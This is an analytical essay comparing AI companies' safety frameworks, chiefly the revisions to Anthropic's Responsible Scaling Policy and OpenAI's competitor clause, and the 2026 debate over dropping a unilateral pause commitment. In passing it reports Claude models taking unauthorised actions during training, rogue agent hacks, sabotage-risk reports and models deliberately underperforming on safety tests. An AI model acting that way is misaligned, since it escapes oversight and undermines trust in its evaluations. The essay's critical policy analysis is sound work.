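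Meta, which got a C-, has added detail on how it identifies risks and how a catastrophe might happen, but the institute found no way to audit whether Meta follows its framework. xAI, which got a D, has thresholds but no procedure that connects crossing one to a decision about release. Lowering every threshold would therefore not make xAI's policy stricter, because crossing one still wouldn't require the company to act.

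### Where rivals score higher than Anthropic

Assessments differ somewhat on which framework is best at managing risk, though the grades don't show this. The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2025 edition judged OpenAI's framework to have a more robust approach to risk management than Anthropic's. That edition came out soon after OpenAI rewrote its framework and before Anthropic rewrote its own.

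SaferAI's results help explain how both judgments can be reasonable. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 51% overall, a figure Stelling and colleagues call the "peer ceiling". Anthropic scored 17 points lower under v2.2.

| Dimension | Anthropic | OpenAI | Peer ceiling | Anthropic's shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 26% | 32% | 47% | 21 points |
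| Risk analysis and evaluation | 21% | 28% | 28% | 7 points |
| Risk treatment | 41% | 38% | 54% | 13 points |
| Risk governance | 49% | 35% | 75% | 26 points |
| Overall | 34% | 33% | 51% | 17 points |

Anthropic's shortfall comes entirely from criteria on which at least one rival scored higher. The largest shortfall is in governance, which is also Anthropic's best dimension. Anthropic was the only company with anything like a dedicated executive risk officer, but adopting the good practices that other companies had written down elsewhere in governance would add 26 points to its score. Anthropic could decide to adopt these practices without any new science.

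In risk analysis, OpenAI's score equals the ceiling after rounding. The ceiling would have been higher if any company had done much better than OpenAI on a criterion in that dimension, so anything Anthropic does better there is worth less than one percentage point of the dimension. OpenAI therefore matched or beat Anthropic on practically every criterion about limits on risk, probably in part because of its definition of severe harm and its preset test scores.

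Risk identification is less clear-cut. OpenAI leads Anthropic by six points, but the ceiling is 15 points above OpenAI's score, so other companies must have some better practices too. OpenAI's lead probably comes partly from its list of abilities that it studies before they qualify for a threshold, such as deliberately underperforming on safety tests. It also publishes five conditions for moving an ability to the main list, including a plausible route to severe harm and some way to measure progress towards it.

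A policy that scored 51% by combining parts of twelve companies' policies might not work well as a whole. But companies can't use the excuse that nobody could reasonably promise more, because each part of the combined policy is something at least one company had already promised.

### What happens when a competitor is less careful

OpenAI's competitor clause, added in April 2025, applies only if a rival has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards and OpenAI has rigorously confirmed this. OpenAI may then relax its own safeguards only if this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, if it admits the change publicly, and if its safeguards remain more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) described the clause more broadly, reporting that OpenAI would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one.

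Stelling and colleagues worry that measuring risk against competitors could let the whole industry loosen its standards together. Suppose five companies each have safeguards that stop 99 of every 100 dangerous requests, and then one releases a model that stops only 80. Under a clause like OpenAI's, each of the others could drop to 81 and argue that it had barely added to the risk, because attackers would use the weakest model anyway. If the first company then repaired its model, the other four would have the weakest safeguards. OpenAI's clause does not require the old safeguards to be restored once the rival improves.

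The duty to announce any relaxation is a useful check on this, since critics could object before other companies followed. But OpenAI may be able to avoid an announcement, because its Safety Advisory Group takes into account the risk already created by other companies' models when it judges whether ordinary safeguards are sufficient. A rival's carelessness could therefore make OpenAI's safeguards look sufficient without OpenAI invoking the clause.

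Anthropic's commitments that depend on its competitors mostly work in the opposite direction. By default, the company doesn't promise to meet the standard it recommends to the industry. It would delay development to meet that standard if it had a clear lead. It would also delay to match its competitors if all of those with similarly advanced models could make strong arguments for safety. If only one competitor adopted a much better safeguard at a reasonable cost, Anthropic would make a significant effort to match it but wouldn't necessarily delay development.

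The burden of proof matters more here than the wording of the conditions. OpenAI must confirm that a rival has been careless before it can relax its default requirements, while Anthropic's extra commitments apply only if it has strong or clear evidence about its rivals. Companies rarely know much about each other's unreleased models, and Anthropic admits that it often won't have enough information to tell which situation it is in. When the companies are uncertain, as they usually are, OpenAI's stricter default still applies and Anthropic's extra commitments don't.

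According to the Future of Life Institute, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or abandoned promises to pause even if competitors don't, and some leading companies gave competition as a reason. The institute's reviewers called this a "moving goalpost" that had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. As an early mover, Anthropic has a particular responsibility, because each company that drops a promise makes it easier for the next to say that keeping it would be a competitive sacrifice.

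The law does little to restore those promises. Like Anthropic, OpenAI keeps a separate document for its legal duties. OpenAI (2026) describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach but notes that it includes internal practices beyond what the law requires. Regulators may therefore be unable to enforce some of the company's strictest commitments.

OpenAI has since asked for rules that would make such clauses unnecessary. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* describes a 30 November 2026 essay in which the company proposed shared standards, so that a cautious developer would not fall behind. Every company would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before passing each capability threshold. OpenAI suggested basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and promised to publish its own progress. Perplexity would be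 easier to check than anything in either framework, but it would be a crude guide to danger, because two models that predict text equally well could differ greatly in how much they would help someone make a weapon.

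## Were requirements loosened as models approached them?

Anthropic has several times loosened a requirement shortly before releasing a model that the requirement might have affected. Of the five changes in the table below, four made the policy easier for the company to follow and one had mixed effects. Four of the five took effect within 16 days of the next major release. Critics accuse the company of changing the rules to suit itself. The timing is consistent with that, but also with the company discovering flaws in a rule when it first has to apply it.

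| Change took effect | What changed | Next major release | Gap | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 October 2024 | Autonomous-replication threshold became a checkpoint | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 22 October 2024 | 7 days | Looser |
| 31 March 2025 | Anthropic dropped its promise to define the next safety level in advance | Claude Opus 4, 22 May 2025 | 52 days | Looser |
| 14 May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer covered two classes of insider | Claude Opus 4, 22 May 2025 | 8 days | Looser |
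| 26 May 2026 | New wording for the novel-weapons threshold (CB-2) | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 9 June 2026 | 14 days | Mixed |
| 8 July 2026 | New wording for the automated-research threshold | Claude Opus 5, 24 July 2026 | 16 days | Looser |

"Looser" here means easier for Anthropic to comply with. A threshold that is harder for a model to cross counts as looser because the requirements it triggers take effect later.

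The table includes these five changes because they look suspicious, so four out of five isn't the rate for all of Anthropic's revisions. The company also releases models so often that a short gap may mean little. Opus 5 came 45 days after Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so a revision on a random day between them would have had about a 36% chance (16 / 45) of falling within 16 days of Opus 5. The eight-day gap before Opus 4 is harder to attribute to chance. The previous major release, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, came 87 days before Opus 4, so the same calculation gives about 9% (8 / 87).

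### The checkpoint and the missed requirements of 2024

Under v2.0, a model that could survive and copy itself without human help no longer automatically triggered ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic said it had chosen the original threshold as a placeholder while it worked out what the threats were.

There is little sign that a model was about to reach this checkpoint. In v2.1, more than five months later, Anthropic still described reaching it as a future event and still applied the lower ASL-2 standard to all its models.

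Anthropic's review of its own compliance, published with v2.0, gives critics better evidence. Anthropic listed four ways in which it had fallen short of the first policy:

| What Anthropic had missed | What happened to the requirement |
|---|---|
| It finished its latest tests three days after the three-month deadline | The interval became six months |
| It changed the autonomy tasks without updating the policy, as one reading of the text required | Anthropic clarified the wording |
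| Some tests left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step | A general duty to match real attackers' efforts replaced the fixed 1% of computing power |
| Tests in one field were not designed to establish the sixfold safety buffer | Anthropic removed the buffer |

Anthropic judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk, and concluded that it needed more flexible policies and better tracking of its compliance. It had a reason to lengthen the testing interval, since the three-month cycle had pushed teams to test often rather than thoroughly. But the missed deadline didn't require a three-month extension, because the testing was only three days late. This is the clearest documented case of Anthropic missing a requirement and then relaxing it, and outsiders know about it only because Anthropic disclosed it.

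### The promise to define the next level

In September 2023 Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. A company that keeps such a promise writes the rules for a dangerous model before it has one that it wants to sell.

In v2.1, Anthropic dropped its 2023 promise to describe the safeguards for each level one level in advance. It said that thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels", so the promise would add needless complexity. It promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. It also said it would describe the safeguards for each threshold before training or deploying a model that reached it, which left much less lead time than the 2023 promise.

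The complexity argument is only partly convincing. A model might need stronger safeguards for weapons but not for automated research, so "the next level" could be ambiguous. But v2.1 had two numbered thresholds for weapons and two for research, so Anthropic could have promised to define the safeguards for the second threshold in each pair before any model reached the first.

Garrison Lovely, a freelance journalist, reported the change on the day Anthropic released Opus 4, in *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*. He pointed out that Anthropic was activating ASL-3 without having defined ASL-4. A spokesperson told him that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and referred him to the October 2024 revision, although the changelog records the decision under March 2025. The spokesperson also denied that Anthropic could change the policy at any time, saying that the board had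 to approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Lovely replied that the Trust itself seemed to be behind on a commitment, since it was supposed to have appointed three of five directors by November 2024 and Anthropic's website listed only four directors.

Lovely revised the article after publication to add Anthropic's defence that the policy still had ASL-4 thresholds. He also clarified that the main version history didn't flag the dropped promise, but a redline (a marked-up copy showing the changes) linked from the same page did discuss it.

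The documents support his corrected account. Anthropic's version history page describes v2.1 as "minor updates" and mentions the new promise to reconsider thresholds, but not the promise it replaced. Anthropic does state that it decided not to keep the old promise, but in the changelog at the end of the policy, where few people would look.

A commenter on Lovely's article asked whether Anthropic had technically broken its word, since it activated ASL-3 as a precaution and had not determined that Opus 4 needed it. Accepting that defence would defeat the purpose of the promise. Anthropic's policy was to treat a model as dangerous when it couldn't rule the danger out, and it might never have been certain that a model had reached ASL-3. It could then have put off defining ASL-4 indefinitely.

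### The insiders excluded before Claude Opus 4

Eight days before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the list of people its ASL-3 security had to stop. The standard had already excluded "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders.

In a footnote, Anthropic defined a "sophisticated" insider by access rather than skill. The term covers anyone who has standing access to the systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. The standard still covered employees without such access, but it no longer had to cover those best placed to steal the weights, even if they were acting alone.

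Anthropic gave two reasons. First, the weapons threat it worried about involved many people using an unguarded model, and a universal jailbreak (one trick that unlocks most forbidden answers) was more likely than theft to make that possible. Second, few employees could steal the model, so they did not significantly affect the risk.

The second reason is weak without an estimate of how likely each employee is to steal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people have access and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of taking the weights in a given year. The chance of a theft is then about 1% a year. A single thief could also put the weights online, which would produce the large group of unguarded users that Anthropic feared. Anthropic couldn't reverse such a leak the way it can patch a jailbreak.

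One commenter under Lovely's article wrote that Anthropic had "quietly weakened its security requirements" about a week earlier. Someone who appears to be Lovely, judging by the link in the reply, agreed and called this a more significant retreat than the one in the article. "Quietly" is again only partly accurate. Anthropic called the change a "minor revision", but its notice named both groups of insiders, though it omitted the definition readers needed to tell how many employees the exclusion covered.

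The change may have made no difference to Anthropic's actual security. In October 2024, Anthropic planned to end standing high-level access to the weights and require a colleague's approval for temporary access. Both measures would hinder the insiders it later excluded from the requirement. In v2.2 it also committed to improving protection against insiders as it prepared for higher levels.

If Anthropic could not show that it met the ASL-3 standard, v2.2 required it to find equally good interim measures or to restrict deployment and further scaling. Failing the old version of the standard could therefore have delayed Opus 4. The changelog doesn't address whether Anthropic's security would have passed under the old wording. Of the five changes, this one gives the most reason for suspicion, and a direct answer would have removed most of that suspicion.

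### The revisions of May and July 2026

Anthropic changed the CB-2 threshold in two opposite directions. The first row of this comparison is looser and the second is tighter.

| | v3.1 | Since v3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | Significantly help groups such as a moderately resourced team with expert backing | Replace a scarce specialist, from designing the weapon to using it |
| Possible harm | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

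The new threshold no longer covers a model that gives a team of experts significant help with an exceptionally deadly weapon but can't replace a specialist. It does cover a model that could replace a specialist in making a weapon about as harmful as COVID-19, which the old threshold did not. Whether the revision helped Anthropic therefore depends on what its next model could do.

Anthropic said in the changelog only that the new wording would "better track the threat model of concern", and didn't describe how any model would have fared under the old wording. But it had less to gain from evasion than in 2025, because crossing CB-2 would not have forced it to halt. Its plan for models above the threshold was the same in v3.1 as it is now.

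The July revision made the research threshold harder to cross by excluding cases where AI merely makes up for a slowdown elsewhere.

That may have been close to Anthropic's situation. In its August Risk Report, covering the period up to 15 July, the company was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the speedup of 2025. But it thought its models had been "a key factor in the faster trends continuing", according to Zinner. If the models' contribution was large enough, the threshold could have been crossed under the old wording but not under the new. Anthropic didn't publish enough for outsiders to calculate this.

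The margin was also small enough that a minor change of wording could decide the result. Anthropic reported an acceleration of less than a factor of 2, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the unredacted report. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, a week after the revision, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

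However, Anthropic declared the threshold met in November, four months after making it harder to meet. A company determined to avoid that finding could have revised the text again. Anthropic made the declaration in a filing to investors, five days after METR published its doubts, so it may have felt pressure to do so.

Outside comment on either revision is hard to find. Tech Jack Solutions, a trade site, covered the May version and mostly remarked on how often the policy was changing. It suggested that some details of the new threshold were not public, but Anthropic had linked a redline beside the new version. The 2025 changes drew more attention, perhaps because Lovely wrote about one of them on the day of a major release.

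### Telling evasion from learning

Anthropic's handling of its automated research threshold shows how applying a rule to a real model can expose the rule's flaws, and also why outsiders remain suspicious. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, but admitted that this was becoming harder to rule out and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. Even so, it responded cautiously to the uncertainty by publishing a report on the model's sabotage risk, as it had promised with the previous model. Two weeks later, the rewritten policy removed the entry-level threshold, but it also introduced regular Risk Reports that don't depend on crossing a threshold.

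Advance notice would make the two explanations easier to tell apart. In v2.1, Anthropic promised to publish changes before they took effect but didn't say how long before. Version 3.4 allows it to publish them the day they take effect. If Anthropic had announced each change when it did but waited 30 days to apply it, four of the five would have taken effect after the next major release. The company would have had to judge those models by the old rules or explain why it could not. It could still exempt changes that tighten the policy from the waiting period.

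Anthropic could also assess the first model after each revision under both the old and new versions of the policy. If the result is the same, the revision can't have been a way to let that model pass. Anthropic could use any difference as a real example when defending the new wording. The company already says it will strive not to make a Roadmap goal less ambitious simply because it can't achieve it, but the policy has no equivalent rule for thresholds.

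Changes that burden Anthropic are also evidence of learning. Version 2.1 added a threshold for helping state weapons programmes on the same day that it dropped the promise about ASL-4. In November 2026, after Anthropic had declared the research threshold met, Amodei announced in an essay that the company had raised the safety and security standards it must meet before training its next model. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company postponed that training by at least six weeks and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, although The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days in the same essay.

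GovAI argued after the February rewrite that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't follow. That is a fair defence of loosening a rule, but the company must identify the constraint while outsiders can still object. Anthropic has recently moved a little in that direction. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reported that the company disclosed in early November that it was considering an RSP update to preserve human control over the development of its models. Co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), promised a report within weeks on the company's pace and where it stood against the policy. If Anthropic publishes that report before it changes the policy, readers can check the evidence against the rules that applied when the company collected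 it.

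## How was the removal of the unilateral pause commitment judged in 2026?

Anthropic's earlier revisions each loosened one or two rules. In version 3.0, on 24 February 2026, it withdrew the promise behind all of them, which was to stop training or releasing models if its safeguards weren't ready. Some of the best-informed critics had never expected Anthropic to keep that promise if doing so would badly hurt the company, and a few thought it was right to give it up. They objected more to Anthropic having let people rely on the promise for over two years. Anthropic has since paused some of its work, though no rule required it to.

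### What version 3.0 removed and what replaced it

Anthropic deleted the statement that it would not train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm without adequate protections. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund point out in GovAI's commentary on the rewritten policy that it is now unclear whether Anthropic would pause even if it failed to meet the smaller set of unilateral commitments that remain.

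The company also dropped duties that would have applied to more capable models. Under the old policy, once a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. It now only recommends that the industry do something similar and have security strong enough to stop state-backed thieves. Anthropic also removed radiological and nuclear weapons from the policy without explanation, perhaps because it no longer thought they were likely to lead to a catastrophe.

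The changes did not weaken any protection already in use, because Anthropic kept the ASL-3 safeguards and promised to maintain or improve them. It also added the Roadmap, the Risk Reports and a threshold for sabotage by AI systems.

The new policy includes disclosure requirements that much of the coverage missed. Anthropic must admit when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk that rivals already create. If it thinks the industry's overall risk is high and goes ahead partly because of what rivals are doing, it must publish what it knows about their models and safeguards, how the comparison with rivals affected its decision, the benefits of continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation.

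### The three competitor scenarios

Appendix A of the policy describes three situations in which Anthropic would do more than its basic plan. Two apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those past the threshold for automated research.

| Scenario | What Anthropic must know | What it would do | Would it delay development? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic leads | It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, for as long as it has a significant lead |
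| Competitors are careful | There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make a strong argument for safety | Match or exceed their reduction of risk | Yes, until it matches them |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | There is strong evidence that the safeguard is a significant improvement and would cost Anthropic no more than it cost the competitor | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

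Anthropic therefore promises to use the time a lead gives it to work on safety. If it is three months ahead, it would delay for up to about three months and then resume, whether or not it was ready. But this promise doesn't cover a lead in models that could help design a novel weapon, unless they also meet the definition of "highly capable".

Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors is easy to escape because it applies only if all of them are careful, so one careless company releases Anthropic from the duty to match the others. If five rivals have highly capable models and each has an independent 80% chance of being able to make a strong argument for safety, the chance that all five can is only about 33% (0.8⁵).

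This promise could still do some good if other companies copied it. With only two companies at the frontier, the first to make a strong safety argument would oblige the other to match it, but with six, five would have to make one before the sixth had any obligation. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy still includes the appendix.

### The argument for dropping the promise

Anthropic set out its official case in the policy and in the announcement published with it. The argument has four premises:

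1. The total risk of catastrophe depends on what all the leading developers do.
2. If Anthropic stopped alone, others would carry on, and the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.
3. Anthropic would then lose its ability to do safety research and to benefit the public.
4. One company may be unable to build the safeguards that the old policy implied for very capable models, so keeping the promise could mean stopping for a long time.

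The conclusion is that Anthropic should not promise to pause regardless of what others do, because keeping that promise could make the world less safe.

In remarks to TIME that thezvi reproduces, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, argued that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models" and denied that the company was making a U-turn. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* notes that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators.

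Holden Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic and led the rewrite, stressed design flaws in the old policy more than competition in his personal post. He thought the main flaw was that the promise to pause put pressure on Anthropic's judgement of its own models. If staff concluded that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, the company would have to pause, which could damage it badly. He had felt enormous pressure to conclude that models were below the thresholds, though he didn't think Anthropic had made any unreasonable decisions.

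Karnofsky also doubted that a pause would warn anyone. A developer may become unable to show that a model is safe long before it can show others that it is dangerous. Anthropic had found this with biological weapons. It supported a laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Karnofsky thought that a company that paused before it could demonstrate the danger would seem to be raising a false alarm, while its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit staff.

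Karnofsky also disagreed with the policy's official text, which attributes the problem to collective action. He didn't think the race to build powerful AI was mainly a coordination problem or that it resembled a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, both sides would rather stop together than race, and they race only because neither trusts the other to stop. A reliable agreement would solve that. But a rival that would rather race whatever Anthropic does has no reason to agree to stop, and only a government could make it. Karnofsky believed that at least some companies close behind the leaders would see a pause as an opportunity. If he is right, the competitor scenarios in Appendix A will achieve little, and he did describe them mainly as a signal of Anthropic's intentions.

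He has a financial interest in Anthropic, so he is not a neutral witness, but later events give some support to his claim about distorted judgement. In November 2026 Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold for automated research, when doing so no longer obliged it to stop. That fits the idea that a company admits bad news more easily when the admission has milder consequences. This is only one case, though, and Anthropic may instead have made the declaration because progress had become too fast to deny.

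### Did Anthropic need to drop it?

The old policy already allowed for careless rivals, so the collective-action argument can't by itself explain the rewrite. The exception had grown with each major version:

| Version | When Anthropic could go ahead without the required safeguards | What it had to do |
|---|---|---|
| v1.0 | In an extreme emergency, such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe | Consult governments |
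| v2.0 to v2.2 | When another leading developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and posed a serious risk to the world | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |
| v3.0 | Whenever its leaders judge that the benefits justify the risk, as long as it keeps the protections it still promises | Explain its reasoning in a Risk Report |

thezvi identifies the main difference between the last two rows. Under version 2, Anthropic could relax its safeguards only if someone else was already crossing the line without equivalent protections. Now it can cross first. When a rival really is being reckless, the two versions allow much the same thing. The rewrite matters most when Anthropic is in front, or when it doesn't know what its rivals are doing.

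GovAI researchers objected to keeping the old exception. If Anthropic could go ahead only by showing that it added little to the total risk, it would be tempted to claim this even when it was untrue. This is a real problem, but version 3.0 doesn't remove it, because Anthropic can still make the same argument in a Risk Report, with the approval of its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

The collective-action argument doesn't explain why Anthropic had to withdraw its promise in February 2026. Anthropic admits in the policy that the situation it fears, in which one developer stops and the others race ahead, "has not yet arisen", so the argument shows only why it might one day have needed to break the promise. Karnofsky's argument about distorted judgement explains the timing better, because he thought the damage was happening every day. He also believed that waiting until the promise was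 about to require a pause would send a much worse signal to other companies.

Whether a lone pause achieves little depends on the type of danger. If a novice can get the same help with a weapon from five companies' models, taking one away may hardly matter. But risks that begin inside each company add up. Suppose each of five developers has an independent 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe through its own misaligned models. The combined risk is about 4.9% a year if all five carry on and 3.9% if one stops. The pause would remove about a fifth of the danger, unless it made the others less careful or prevented some important safety research. The argument for carrying on is therefore much weaker for sabotage by AI systems than for weapons.

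Anthropic's evidence that the higher safeguards are unachievable is also incomplete. Its announcement cites RAND's view that SL5, the top security level, is "currently not possible", but Anthropic's own recommendations to the industry ask for roughly SL4, one level lower. Karnofsky claimed that Anthropic had no plausible way to withstand attacks by states within about two years unless it paused or put security ahead of almost everything else. His claim depends on what the company is willing to give up as well as on what is technically possible.

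Hashim made a similar point more bluntly in *The end of voluntary pauses*, an article for the newsletter Transformer. He accused Anthropic of playing word games and thought "will not" was more accurate. He's right about pausing, since a company can always pause. Anthropic's stronger argument is that pausing would be unwise, and it would have been clearer if it had rested its case on that.

### How outsiders judged the change

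Hashim thought voluntary pause commitments were meant to build political support, so that governments would eventually hold every company to a minimum standard. That hadn't happened, and now the company that seemed most committed to safety was admitting that nobody could rely on it to stop. He hoped the failure would at least strengthen the case for rules that companies can't discard so easily.

Chris Painter of METR gave TIME a more mixed view. He liked the emphasis on published risk reports and safety goals that outsiders could verify. But he took the change as a sign that Anthropic needed to shift into triage, because methods for assessing and reducing risk were falling behind the models. He also worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which the danger could rise gradually and never set off an alarm because there was no fixed threshold at which to react.

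Painter's worry later gained some support, because METR thought Anthropic might have crossed the research threshold almost four months before the company declared that it had. But Anthropic announced a pause within weeks of that declaration, so something did eventually prompt it to act.

Williams and Freund of GovAI changed their minds as they studied the update. Their first reaction was "rather negative", mainly because they thought Anthropic had become more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A company that breaks a promise to pause attracts public scrutiny and perhaps regulators' attention. They doubted that a Risk Report would provoke the same reaction, even if Anthropic used it to call the risk unacceptable and then justify the release. A pause would also have credibly signaled that Anthropic took the danger seriously.

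They ended up more positive. They had already thought a pause unlikely, knew about the exception for careless rivals, and thought the collective action problem was real. They also valued the Risk Reports, especially because these cover models that Anthropic uses only internally, and because no other leading company explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way. They still wanted Anthropic to make more unilateral commitments, such as a minimum level of staffing or investment for its safety goals, or required board approval for releasing models above a certain capability level. They also argued that if only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should, by its own logic, campaign harder for it.

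Williams and Freund's final judgement rests partly on a choice among three options for Anthropic: keep the promise and stop, keep it and use the exception, or drop it openly. They preferred the last. But Anthropic could also have promised to pause for a short, fixed period, such as 30 days, whenever a model crossed a threshold before the recommended safeguards were ready, and to publish its evidence during that time. Such a pause would have given governments and rivals a clear moment to respond without forcing Anthropic out of the race. It wouldn't have made an unsafe model safe, and rivals might have ignored it, but it would have preserved much of the signal that Williams and Freund were sorry to lose.

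They also feared that other companies would use the update as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Google DeepMind and Meta have also retreated from promises to pause, which the Future of Life Institute's reviewers thought had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. It is hard to know how much Anthropic's example contributed, since they all face the same competition.

The harshest of the detailed responses, from thezvi, was about trust. He thanked Anthropic for admitting in advance that it wasn't going to keep its promises, and thought this showed more integrity than quietly breaking them later. But he argued that breaking a promise does harm even when it is the right decision. People had made decisions based on the promise, and governments and other companies would now find Anthropic's word less useful. He wanted the company to stop calling its plans "commitments" and say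 it "intends" to do things.

He compared the episode with an earlier disappointment. Many people had understood from Anthropic's staff that the company would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities, and when it did, they heard that it had never strictly promised not to. Anyone who lost faith in the company then had less reason to accept the RSP as a replacement.

Even so, thezvi had seen almost nobody argue that Anthropic should stop just because it once said it would. He quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the LessWrong forum and wants Anthropic to stop scaling and campaign for a general pause. Habryka called the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he still wanted people to hold the company accountable. He thought that if Anthropic had stopped only because of its RSP, it would have looked like a company that had accidentally sabotaged itself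 and now wanted to hold everyone else back.

### What had Anthropic's staff told people?

Karnofsky wrote that the policy had always been open to revision and had always included language about other developers not following similar rules. He accepted that Anthropic was responsible for giving people the impression that the policy was firmer. Commenters on his post argued over how far staff had encouraged that impression.

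Habryka said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the RSP tied them to the mast like Ulysses, so that they couldn't give in to temptation. Some also told him they were ready to pause if they couldn't protect their models from state-backed hackers. He made an exception for Karnofsky, who he said had consistently described a weaker commitment.

The best-known written evidence is a 2023 exchange that thezvi reproduces. Someone complained that the RSP didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear", quoted the sentence in which Anthropic committed to pausing, and dismissed the complaint as lazy. In 2026 he defended the reply, saying that he had been describing the policy's conditions and had never claimed that Anthropic wouldn't change them.

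Hubinger has a point on a literal reading, because the complaint was about clarity. But he defended the policy by citing a sentence that said "we commit to pause", without mentioning that the company might later change its mind. Most readers would have taken this as reassurance that Anthropic would stop.

Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supports the new policy, thought the Hubinger quotation was a bad example. But he agreed that the first version of the RSP and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 had presented "a much more ironclad view" of the commitments than version 3.0 reflects. He called this poor judgement and included himself in the criticism. He also accepted that the RSP had played some role in recruiting people who cared about safety. These admissions deserve more weight than Habryka's memory of private conversations or Hubinger's defence of himself, because they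 hurt Thomas's own side.

The later text did include a condition about competitors, but GovAI notes that it was in a footnote, and thezvi describes it as meant for emergencies. A promise that holds except in an emergency is much firmer than one that holds only if everyone else joins in. Staff who repeated the first kind of promise were describing version 2 fairly accurately, but they were too confident that Anthropic would keep it.

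Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had assessed companies' policies around the Bletchley summit, asked when Anthropic had decided that its commitments depended on a favourable environment. He said people want commitments for the times when keeping them is hard. Thomas replied that there was no single moment of decision, but that staff had had wide access to early discussion of something like version 3.0 since January 2025.

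That was 13 months before the public heard about it. In the meantime, Anthropic published version 2.2 with the promise still in it. Anthropic could have told readers in May 2025 that the promise was under review, even though the board approved the rewrite only shortly before its release. This is a significant omission for a company that won praise for its candour in February 2026.

### The pauses of 2026

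In version 3.1, effective 2 April, Anthropic stated that it may still pause. This corrected any impression that version 3.0 had ruled pausing out, but a company can always stop its own work, and the statement gave outsiders no way to predict when Anthropic would do so.

Anthropic's conduct is better evidence. On 31 August it disclosed that it had paused some of its higher-risk training after Claude models took unauthorised actions. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the company said it wanted time to add real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes, the sealed environments where models are trained and tested. It also agreed to work with METR on an independent review. Anthropic had previously argued that it had no immediate need to pause as long as it followed its own safety rules.

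This pause shows an advantage of discretion. The old promise depended on models crossing thresholds for weapons or automated research, and a model that misbehaves during a test may not have crossed either. Anthropic could respond to a danger the old policy didn't cover. But the public found out only afterwards, and Anthropic chose which training to stop, for how long, and what would count as fixing the problem.

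August was also an easy time for Anthropic to pause, because OpenAI had already paused some of its own training after the Hugging Face attack. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) compares the two pauses. Anthropic had less reason to fear that its main rival would race ahead, so its decision is weak evidence of what it would do if every competitor continued at full speed.

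OpenAI's slowdown is a problem for the argument behind version 3.0. Karnofsky had predicted that no leading company would pause or slow down by a significant amount on its own because of a policy like the RSP. Six months later, OpenAI slowed development of its Astra model, partly because its framework required it to. The delay lasted only weeks, which may not be what Karnofsky meant by "significant", but a written rule still helped slow a company during a race, and he seemed not to expect even that.

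Anthropic's leaders also became more outspoken, which answers part of the criticism from the spring. thezvi had complained that they rarely spoke openly about the full danger, and he quoted a commenter who argued that political will depends partly on what developers tell the public. In June, Anthropic warned that AI might soon be able to build itself (Fortune, *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself*, 2026). In September, Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow frontier AI development. A company that believes the collective-action argument has to make this kind of call, but the call is not a pause, because the company can make it while continuing at full speed itself.

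The pause that Anthropic announced on 30 November is much stronger evidence. It added to a delay of at least six weeks in training the next model, about as long as the gap between the company's major releases that summer. That is a real cost for a company preparing to sell shares to the public. In April thezvi had promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever took a pause that was both extended and importantly costly. The November pause nearly meets that test, and will clearly meet it if it lasts several months.

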